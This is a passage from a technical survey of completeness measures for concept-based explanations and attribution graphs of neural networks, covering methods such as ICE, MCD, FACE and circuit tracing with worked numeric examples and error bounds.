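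Their method differs from the original in using a map with 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 500 and no threshold. For skin lesions, they also replace accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for an uninformative classifier even if one class is rare. This avoids the problem with unbalanced classes, but it makes the scores hard to compare with those based on accuracy.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) uses the name "concept completeness score" for a different quantity. The paper studies models that predict from named concepts plus an extra vector with no assigned meaning. The score is high if the predictions stay similar when the model computes the extra vector from the concepts instead of from the input. The paper notes that the score can be 1 even if the prediction is opaque, for instance if the model uses the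 extra vector to choose a rule and nobody can tell why it chose that one.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared the search of Yeh and colleagues, under the name ConceptSHAP, with four other methods on seven language models. Each method found 20 concepts for each of four text-classification tasks. To test completeness, they replaced the activations with a version rebuilt from the concepts and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. This avoids the problem with true labels, because a method also gets credit for reproducing the model's mistakes.

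The table shows the averages for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Coherence measures how similar sentences that share a concept are, with 0 meaning no more similar than two random sentences. The last column shows how often removing one active concept changes the prediction.

| Method | Predictions unchanged | Coherence | Predictions changed by removing a concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
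| Independent component analysis | 93.6% | 0.04 | 3.7% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 0.39 | 2.4% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3% | 0.10 | 7.3% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 88.9% | 0.07 | 16.0% |
| ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues | 96.4% | 0.37 | 17.6% |

ConceptSHAP found the most coherent concepts for this model but was among the least complete methods, though it was designed for completeness. It was more complete on smaller models, leaving 94% to 98% of predictions unchanged on the five smallest. It was also slow, because training runs all the language model's layers above the chosen one. On the largest model it took about 46 minutes, compared with 14 for ClassifSAE.

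Concepts can have high completeness without being interpretable. Independent component analysis, a statistical technique that splits data into independent signals, preserved more than 99% of the predictions on five of the seven models. But its concepts were active in every sentence, so nobody could tell what a concept meant by looking at the sentences that shared it.

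## Concept contributions that add up to the prediction

The completeness score describes a set of concepts over a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain why the model turned down a particular application. Attributions explain individual predictions, but only in terms of the input features. Several groups of researchers have tried to find concepts that preserve what the prediction needs and whose contributions to each prediction sum to the output. They look for concepts from which they can rebuild a layer's activations. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the prediction head should give nearly the same output. If the head is also simple enough, that output splits into one term per concept.

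### Rebuilding a layer from its concepts

An encoder $E$ turns the activations $z = \Phi(x)$ into concept scores $v = E(z)$, and a decoder $D$ turns the scores back into activations. Kůr and colleagues call the pair a concept autoencoder. Running the prediction head $h$ on the rebuilt activations gives the rebuilt model

$$f_A(x) = h\big(D(E(\Phi(x)))\big).$$

Yeh and colleagues' map $g$ also turns concept scores into activations, but they trained it to recover the right label, so its output need not resemble the original activations. Most concept-discovery methods instead minimize reconstruction error, which requires neither labels nor the prediction head.

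Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the common concept extraction methods all solve the same problem. Given a matrix $A$ whose rows are the activations of many inputs, they find concept scores $U$ and concept directions $V$ that minimize $\|A - UV^{\top}\|^2$. The methods differ in the constraints they place on $U$ and $V$.

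| Method | Constraint | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | Each input gets exactly one concept | Can't describe a patch that shows two concepts |
| PCA | The directions are perpendicular | Smallest reconstruction error for a given number of concepts |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | No score or direction has a negative entry | Concepts can only add up, like the parts of an object |
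| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the scores, and only a few are nonzero | Can use more concepts than the layer has dimensions |

On the last layer of the image network ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's concepts changed much more than those of the other two methods when Fel and colleagues repeated the search on different subsets of the images. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) applies the same template to models trained to predict through labeled concepts, since these also describe activations as nonnegative combinations of a set of directions.

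A sparse autoencoder computes the score of concept $i$ from the activations $z$ as $v_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_i \cdot z + \beta_i)$ and reconstructs the activations as $\sum_i v_i u_i + \beta$, where $u_i$ is the concept's direction and $\beta$ is a constant vector. The encoder is nonlinear, but the decoder is affine, meaning that it only adds a constant to a weighted sum of directions. PCA, NMF and k-means also have affine decoders, and whether the contributions add up to the prediction depends on this property.

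### ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, introduced a method known as ICE, which applies NMF to the last layer of an image network. They collect the activations at every position of many images from one class and factor them as

$$Z = SP + R,$$

where $S$ holds the concept scores at each position, $P$ holds the concept directions, and $R$ is the residual, the part that the concepts fail to rebuild. For a new image they keep $P$ fixed and look for the scores that fit best.

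In the networks they study, the prediction head averages the activations over all positions, multiplies by a weight vector $w$ and adds a bias $b$. The class score therefore splits into three terms:

$$f(x) = \bar{s}\,Pw + \bar{r}\,w + b,$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the image's averaged concept scores and residual. Concept $i$ has the weight $(Pw)_i$, which is the same for every image, and its contribution is that weight times its average score. The contributions and the bias add up to the rebuilt output, which leaves out $\bar{r}\,w$.

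Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this omission by counting how often the rebuilt model picked the same class as the original and by comparing their class scores. PCA was the most faithful, NMF came close, and clustering was the worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, the models rebuilt with PCA and NMF lost 2% to 5% in accuracy when used as classifiers. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who needs exact explanations could accept this loss and deploy the rebuilt model, so that the explanation describes the model in use.

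Zhang and colleagues also asked 157 people to look at an image with one region highlighted and pick the matching concept out of five. Across three combinations of network and dataset, people were right 63% to 81% of the time with NMF and 38% to 57% with PCA. People understood PCA least, although it preserved the predictions best. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PCA finds directions that summarize the data efficiently even when one end of a direction doesn't mean anything.

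### An exact sum can still miss the output

A small example shows what the residual does. Suppose a layer has three activations, which are $(2, 1, 1)$ for some input, and the head has weights $(2, -1, 1)$ and bias 1. The model's output is $1 + 4 - 1 + 1 = 5$. An analyst has found two concepts, which correspond to the first two activations, so the concept scores are 2 and 1 and the rebuilt activations are $(2, 1, 0)$.

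The concepts contribute $2 \times 2 = 4$ and $-1 \times 1 = -1$. With the bias they sum to 4, which is the output of the rebuilt model, but the network's output is 5. A user who checks only that the contributions add up to the rebuilt output will miss this error of 1, which arose when the decoder rebuilt the activations.

### Counting the remainder as a concept

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, close this gap by giving the remainder its own contribution. They also let each concept be a subspace with several dimensions, because they see no reason why a network should store each concept along a single direction.

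Their method first groups activation vectors with sparse subspace clustering, which puts vectors together when each is a combination of a few others in the group. PCA on each group then gives a basis for that concept's subspace. Finally, they add the orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts. Each activation vector, averaged over the image, now splits into parts $z = z^1 + \dots + z^{m} + z^{\perp}$. Because the head is linear apart from its bias, the class score splits in the same way:

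$$f(x) = b + \sum_{l=1}^{m} w \cdot z^l + w \cdot z^{\perp}.$$

In the example above, the complement is the third number. It contributes 1, and the total is 5.

The contributions are meaningful only if the split is unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces share a direction, which held in all their experiments. This assumption is too weak to guarantee a unique split. For example, three different lines in a plane share no direction, yet a vector in that plane can be split among them in infinitely many ways. The subspaces must be independent as a group, which is likely when there are only a few of them in a layer with 2,048 dimensions.

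The sum would be just as exact for subspaces chosen at random, since the complement takes up whatever they miss. What matters is how much ends up there. Vielhaben and colleagues measure this with their own completeness score,

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\|w^{\perp}\|^2}{\|w\|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the class's weight vector that lies in the complement. In the example, the weights have squared length 6 and the complement accounts for 1, so $\eta = 5/6$, or about 0.83. Unlike the accuracy-based score, this one depends only on the weights and the subspaces. If the third activation were 10 instead of 1, the complement would contribute 10 to the output, and $\eta$ would still be 0.83.

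For one photograph of a police van, five concepts reached a score of 0.5. They roughly corresponded to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, a building, and tires. The concepts for windows and livery dominated the prediction. The complement, mostly background, was the only part that lowered the class score.

Over ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a score of 0.5, while ICE needed 146.7, about 30 times as many. This comparison favors MCD in two ways. First, the test used a version of ICE based on PCA instead of the NMF that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Second, an MCD concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, while an ICE concept has only one. MCD therefore gives people fewer concepts to name, but its 4.8 concepts cover roughly 212 dimensions, compared with 147 for ICE.

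Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept covering the whole space would score best on any such count, so they also examined how distinct the concepts were. A k-means variant needed only 2.7 concepts, but these were broad and hard to tell apart. In the PCA version, one concept covered the object and the rest were barely active. This is supported by a separate test in which they removed the image regions belonging to each concept, in order of contribution. Accuracy stopped falling after the first concept with PCA but kept falling with MCD. I find this better evidence for multi-dimensional concepts than the ratio of 30.

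### Bounds on what the concepts lose

The MCD sum is exact only if it includes the complement and the head is affine. Kůr and colleagues ask what still holds when an analyst drops the complement or explains an earlier layer. They define five errors, each a root-mean-square difference over a distribution of inputs.

| Error | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Reconstruction error (RE) | The layer's activations and the rebuilt activations |
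| Fidelity error (FE) | The model's output and the rebuilt model's output |
| Model completeness error (MCE) | The model's output and the best prediction that any function could make from the concept scores |
| Additivity error (ADD) | The rebuilt model's output and the sum of the contributions and a baseline value |
| Attribution error (ATE) | The model's output and that same sum |

Their result about the concepts themselves is a chain of two inequalities:

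$$\mathrm{MCE} \le \mathrm{FE} \le L \cdot \mathrm{RE}.$$

The left inequality holds because decoding the scores and applying the head is one function of the concept scores, so the best function can't do worse. The right one requires the head to be Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, which means that for every input the two outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Squaring, averaging over inputs and taking the square root preserves the inequality.

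In the three-number example, $L$ is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{6}$ or about 2.45. The rebuilt activations are off by 1, so the output can be off by at most 2.45, though it is actually off by 1. The output error would reach the limit only if the activation error were parallel to the weight vector. The example also shows that the two quantities on the left can differ. If the third activation were 1 for every input, the fidelity error would be 1. The model completeness error would be 0, because a head with a bias of 2 would recover every output from the two concept scores.

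Perfect reconstruction makes all three errors 0, so it guarantees complete concepts. Concepts can also be complete without perfect reconstruction, because a head may ignore most of a layer, and the concepts don't need to capture the part it ignores.

### Better reconstruction does not always mean better predictions

Reducing the reconstruction error lowers the upper bound on the fidelity error, but the fidelity error itself can still rise. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods based on NMF, with 25 concepts per class. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE had a lower mean squared reconstruction error than the paper's own method (0.296 against 0.497), but it changed the class probabilities more, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of 0.359 against 0.220. For images of trains, the network recognized all of the originals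 but only 40% of them from the activations reconstructed by the third method, CRAFT.

FACE avoids this by adding the prediction to the objective:

$$\min_{U, W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UW^{\top}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{\top})\big),$$

where $W$ holds the concept directions, and the KL term compares the class probabilities before and after reconstruction. The weight $\lambda$ needs care, because on ImageNet very large values made the explanations less faithful and even reduced accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people can understand the resulting concepts.

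Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on language models check fidelity for the same reason. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measures how much the model's next-token predictions worsen. Reconstruction error and the damage to predictions both fell steadily as the autoencoders grew, with the number of active concepts held fixed. Reconstruction error is therefore a fair guide to this damage within one family of autoencoders, though it can mislead across methods.

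The increase in prediction loss is still noticeable, ranging from 0.080 to 0.238 nats per token across nine language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters it was 0.089, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 9% less probability. Treating one dominant direction of the activations separately cut the increase by 44% for Qwen 2.5, but by less than 11% for each of the other eight models.

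### When the contributions add up

Concept scores can play the part that input features play in ordinary attribution. Write $\gamma = h \circ D$ for the decoded head, which turns concept scores directly into an output, and let the baseline value be $b = \gamma(0)$, the output with every concept absent. Kůr and colleagues study three rules for the contribution of concept $i$:

- Insertion adds the concept alone to the baseline: $\gamma(0, \dots, v_i, \dots, 0) - b$.
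- Occlusion removes it from the full set: $\gamma(v) - \gamma(v \text{ with } v_i = 0)$.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the score by the slope: $v_i \cdot \partial\gamma/\partial v_i$.

In the example, $\gamma(v_1, v_2) = 1 + 2v_1 - v_2$ and the scores are $v_1 = 2$ and $v_2 = 1$. For the first concept, insertion gives $5 - 1 = 4$, occlusion gives $4 - 0 = 4$, and gradient-times-input gives $2 \times 2 = 4$. All three give −1 for the second concept.

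The ways of measuring a concept's contribution agree whenever the decoded head is affine. In that case $\gamma(v) = b + \sum_i a_i v_i$, and adding a concept, removing it or multiplying its slope by its value all give a contribution of $a_i v_i$, regardless of the other concepts' values. These contributions sum to $\gamma(v) - b$, so the additivity error is 0. The encoder can be nonlinear, so the result covers sparse autoencoders and NMF at the last layer. It covers class scores but generally not probabilities, because softmax isn't affine.

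With an earlier layer or a nonlinear decoder, the rules can give different contributions. For example, let $\gamma(v_1, v_2) = v_1 v_2$ at $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2 and the baseline value is 0. Insertion gives both concepts 0, because the output stays at 0 when only one is present. Occlusion and gradient-times-input give both concepts 2, for a total of 4. Each rule's total differs from the output by 2.

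Kůr and colleagues limit such errors by the curvature of the decoded head. If its gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathrm{ADD} \le M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|v\|^4\big]}.$$

The proof replaces $\gamma$ with a straight-line approximation. Because of curvature, the rebuilt output can differ from this approximation by up to $\tfrac{M}{2}\|v\|^2$, and so can the sum of the contributions. The rebuilt output and the sum therefore differ by at most $M\|v\|^2$ for each input. In the product example, $M = 1$ and $\|v\|^2 = 5$, so the bound is 5, and the actual error is 2.

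The full guarantee for contributions is then

$$\mathrm{ATE} \le \mathrm{FE} + \mathrm{ADD}.$$

By the triangle inequality, the attribution error (the distance from the model to the sum of contributions) is at most the fidelity error (the distance from the model to the rebuilt model) plus the additivity error (the distance from the rebuilt model to the sum). When the additivity error is 0, the attribution error equals the fidelity error. In the running example, the attribution and fidelity errors are both 1.

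### How tight the bounds are in practice

Kůr and colleagues tested the inequalities on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with k-means, NMF, PCA, sparse autoencoders and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. In each of three runs they used 25,000 images, half to fit the concepts and half to measure the errors. They tried two layers near the output, where the head is affine and $L$ has an exact formula.

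Every bound held, but the fidelity bound was loose. The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of $L \cdot \mathrm{RE}$ just before the final layer and 9% to 11% one stage earlier, and these percentages varied little with the method or the number of concepts. The bound was loose because $L$ measures the head's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, while most of the reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head is not very sensitive. At the earlier layer, errors at different positions in the image also partly canceled when the head averaged them.

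Newly trained heads gain at most about 9%, which suggests that the left inequality is fairly tight but doesn't prove it, because a still better head might exist. For k-means just before the final layer, no better head exists, because the decoded head gives each cluster its average output and no function of the cluster alone can improve on that.

The four methods with affine decoders had additivity errors below 0.00002, but their fidelity errors on the explained class scores were about 6. Their contributions therefore added up almost exactly to an output that was typically about 6 points away from the model's actual score. If the other class scores stay the same, a 6-point shift changes the odds of a class by a factor of about 400.

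For the nonlinear decoder, the attribution bound ranged from about 1,700 to 2,700, far above the additivity errors, which were at most 0.25 for gradient-times-input and 4.5 for occlusion. The test also doesn't match the theorem, which assumes a finite $M$. The decoder contains ReLU units, whose slope jumps, so its gradient generally has no finite $M$, and the test used a value estimated from sampled pairs of points. The curvature bound is currently of little practical use for such decoders, and it is better to measure the additivity error directly.

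Using more concepts didn't reliably improve the contributions. With the nonlinear decoder, the fidelity error fell as the number of concepts grew, but the attribution error for insertion stayed almost constant.

### Exact sums of concepts that people can't recognize

Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the recovery of outputs and don't establish that the concepts mean anything to people. The proofs apply to any pair of functions $E$ and $D$ that rebuilds the activations well, whether or not the concepts are meaningful. The guarantees also don't directly cover methods such as TCAV, which test for a concept without rebuilding activations.

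Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested how well people could identify concepts from MCD, whose contributions sum exactly to the class score. They showed 41 people an image with a highlighted region and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to. People were right 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They recognized about half of the MCD concepts individually, but the concepts within a class looked so alike that they were hard to tell apart.

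Their own version keeps MCD's arithmetic but finds concepts differently. It uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts, to cut each image into pieces, then clusters those pieces instead of individual positions in the layer. People matched these concepts correctly 70% of the time.

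## Showing the unexplained remainder: attribution graphs of language models

Vielhaben and colleagues assigned a separate contribution to whatever their concepts missed at a single layer. A language model has many layers, and any description of them in understandable parts will miss something at each one. Researchers could spread this shortfall over the parts they do understand. The contributions would still add up to the right total, but they would be wrong individually. Listing the shortfall separately as "unexplained" also gives the right total, and it shows how much is missing.

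*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models with attribution graphs. An attribution graph explains one next-word prediction. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the internal units that were active and the output, and its edges show how much one node contributed to another. Extra "error nodes" stand for whatever the units fail to capture.

### Replacing the neurons

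In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. Ameisen and colleagues don't use these neurons as nodes in their graphs, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

They train a transcoder instead. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, but a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues call its units features, though these have nothing to do with input features such as pixels or income. In their cross-layer version, a unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

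$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is a token's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's units, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training also penalizes activity so that only a few units are active at a time. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million units, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million units had an error of 21.7%.

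The replacement model is the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Small errors at one layer change what the next layer receives, so they compound.

### Making the sum exact for one prompt

To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they compute the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention weights and layer normalization denominators at their values from the original run, as Ali and colleagues did for relevance propagation. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and output exactly. *Latent Planning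 Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it.

The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each unit. The input to a unit $t$ is therefore a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, including routes through the fixed attention weights. Each term is one edge of the graph. Tokens and error nodes have no activation, so their edges come directly from their vectors. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

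The edges into a node add up exactly, much like the conserved totals of relevance propagation. The sum would be exact even with a useless transcoder, as with the complement of Vielhaben and colleagues, so the quality of the explanation depends on how much influence the error nodes have.

Ameisen and colleagues give a successful example in which the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through units that promote the right letter in the right position, and then to units that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the activations of the "Digital" or the "Analytics" units, the units for "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph.

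In other cases, the graph is visibly incomplete. A model refused a request, written with scrambled capital letters, for software that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This graph is still more useful than a misleading one because readers can see that the explanation is missing.

### Scoring the remainder

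Ameisen and colleagues measure the error nodes' influence with two scores. Both start from the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these shares, the matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other node over paths of any length. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. When the graph explains a single output, the output node itself has a weight of 1.

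- The **graph replacement score** is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the prompt's tokens to the output rather than starting at an error node.
- The **graph completeness score** is the fraction of incoming edges, weighted by the influence of the node they enter, that come from units or tokens rather than error nodes.

In an invented graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" unit receives 2 from the token "Dallas" and 2 from an error node. It contributes 6 to a "say Austin" unit, which contributes 3 to the output "Austin".

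| Node | Incoming edges | Share explained | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Texas" | 2 from "Dallas", 2 from the error node | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Say Austin" | 6 from "Texas" | 1 | 1 |
| Output "Austin" | 3 from "say Austin" | 1 | 1 |

Two equally strong paths reach the output, one from "Dallas" and one from the error node, so the replacement score is 0.5. The completeness score is the average of the explained shares, $(0.5 + 1 + 1)/3$, or about 0.83. It is higher because it includes the two fully explained steps, even though half of the influence comes from an unknown source. Ameisen and colleagues call this "partial credit".

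Completeness can never be the lower of the two. Let $I_v$ be the weight of a node $v$ with incoming edges, and $\varepsilon_v$ the share of those edges that comes from error nodes. Every path from an error node must enter the graph at some such node, so the error nodes have a total influence of $\sum_v I_v \varepsilon_v$. A path can start only at a token or an error node, so this total is 1 minus the replacement score $R$. The completeness score $C$ divides the same total by the sum of the weights:

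$$1 - C = \frac{\sum_v I_v \varepsilon_v}{\sum_v I_v} = \frac{1 - R}{\sum_v I_v}.$$

The weights sum to the average number of steps in a path, which is at least 1 and is 3 in the example. Longer paths therefore raise completeness relative to replacement. Adding a unit between "Texas" and "say Austin" that only passes the signal on would raise completeness to 0.875, though the graph would explain nothing more.

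Methods with similar completeness scores can have very different replacement scores. On one prompt, graphs built with the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while graphs built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ more because separate transcoders produce longer chains. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer version reduced to units in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can omit steps the original model takes.

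Because the scores use absolute values, a score of 0.6 doesn't imply that the units produce 60% of the output's value. If a unit receives 5 from a token and −3 from an error node, the signed contributions sum exactly to its input of 2, but the scores assign three eighths of the influence to the error node. Using absolute values is still sensible because it keeps opposing errors from canceling.

### What graphs score in practice

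A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it and count the pruned nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the resulting loss with a prompt whose completion is another acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. A graph small enough for people to read therefore scores lower than the full graph, so a reported score is hard to interpret without the size of the graph.

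*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives such a number for the real version of the Dallas prompt. In a graph from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the paper's method sorted 458 of 1,182 units into eight labeled groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". The resulting subgraph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, so almost half of the influence on the output came from outside the groups. A handmade subgraph with 21 units in five groups scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

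The larger subgraph was only slightly better at predicting what the model would do. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the units for another state and its capital, amplified the units for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the answer changed to "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with their groups of units, for 38 with the handmade groups, and never with random units. Evidently, a few well-chosen units can control an answer while leaving most of the computation unexplained.

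Full graphs of small models now score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. By the formula above, this implies an average path length of about four steps. These scores aren't directly comparable with Birardi and Paulo's, where every ungrouped unit counts as unexplained.

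Long conversations pose a different problem because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages activations over each turn of a conversation before looking for units. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, this reduces the graph from about 128,000 possible nodes to about 5,000 across four layers. The scores still apply to such graphs, but averaging discards detail about individual tokens.

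### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Before attribution graphs, researchers used "completeness" for a stricter test of circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, such as its attention heads, that is thought to perform a particular task. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is the indirect object, Mary, and they found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for producing it.

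A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is switched off. Wang and colleagues also required completeness. If $F$ measures performance, $M$ is the model and $C$ is the circuit, then for every set $K$ of parts in the circuit,

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K).$$

Removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model should have the same effect. Faithfulness is the case where nothing is removed.

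A faithful circuit can still be incomplete if the model has redundant parts. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two heads, 1 and 2, is active, and both are. A circuit with only head 1 also gives the right answer, so it is faithful. But if we remove head 1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still succeeds because of head 2. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The circuit with both heads passes this test for every choice of $K$. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2. When they switched off the heads that copy the name, backup heads took over.

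Testing every $K$ is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A circuit can therefore pass every test researchers run and still lack a backup head that only an untested subset would reveal.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes the problem using three kinds of gates. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER sums them. A circuit that omits one input of an AND gate or an ADDER loses part of the effect, so a faithfulness test will detect the omission. With an OR gate, one input already gives the full effect, so the test can't detect that the other is missing.

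The parts a search finds also depend on whether researchers corrupt one input in a run that works or restore one input in a run where all inputs are corrupted.

| Gate | Corrupt one input | Restore one input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Output fails | No change |
| OR | No change | Output recovers |
| ADDER | Output falls | Output rises |

Only the ADDER's inputs can be detected under both interventions. Corrupting the inputs of an OR gate one at a time has no effect on its output, so a search that works this way might discard both.

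How faithful a circuit appears also depends on the value that replaces each removed part. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parts, both equal to 1 on the current input, and a circuit contains only the first. Replacing the second part with zero gives an output of 0, and replacing it with its average over the data, say 0.5, gives 0.5. Replacing it with its value from a similar sentence, where it happens to be 1, gives the original output of 1. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that measures of faithfulness change a great deal with seemingly minor changes in how researchers remove parts.

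Computing the graph scores doesn't involve removing anything, so they avoid this choice. Graphs also handle simple redundancy well. If two active units both push the output toward "Mary", both get an edge, even if one would be enough. But by default a graph shows only active units, so it leaves out backups that stay inactive until something else fails and units that matter because something suppresses them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has units that promote declining to answer, and units for familiar people and facts switch them off. Explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing why the declining units are inactive, but a graph could score 1 on both measures without showing this.

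### What the scores cannot see

As in relevance propagation, fixing the attention weights means that the graph leaves out how the model computed them. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer model that has attention and no MLPs. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier and copying it. The graph shows only that "Sally" in the prompt contributed to "Sally" in the output. With no MLPs to replace, there are no error nodes, so both scores would be exactly 1 even though the graph omits how the model found the word to copy.

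Larger models have the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a unit that was active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention. The error nodes don't reflect this omission, because they measure only what the transcoder misses.

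The scores also count a unit as explained whether or not anyone understands it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for image generators, notes that a graph is useful only if its units correspond to meaningful concepts rather than arbitrary directions. People usually label a unit by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their labels for addition units by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labeled one unit as a general one for sums that end in 5, but found that it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Labels for units related to refusals can't be checked this way, because nobody can list all the possible inputs.

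Interventions offer a partial check on labels. By intervening on their groups, Birardi and Paulo could redirect the model's answer in 78% of cases for book authors but only 19% for painters' first names. Der and colleagues found that a graph can predict the effects of interventions well without giving a sensible explanation. Edges in graphs built from single tokens had a better rank correlation with the effects of changing the units than edges in turn-averaged graphs. Yet when they traced why a model had ended a long conversation in repetitive nonsense, the single-token graph led to units labeled "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The turn-averaged graph led to a unit for attempts to override safety rules, which fits the conversation much better.

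Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain everything. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety research that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also attributes the change to an urgent need to catch and investigate misbehavior in current models, which do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

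## Does a complete attribution show what happens when an input changes?

Researchers who build attribution graphs test them by changing a unit and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. People who use attributions to input features often skip this step and infer the effect of a change from the scores. If credit history received 1.1 of the 2.0 points between a refused applicant and an approved profile, they expect a better credit history to help. If a feature received 0, they conclude that it doesn't matter.

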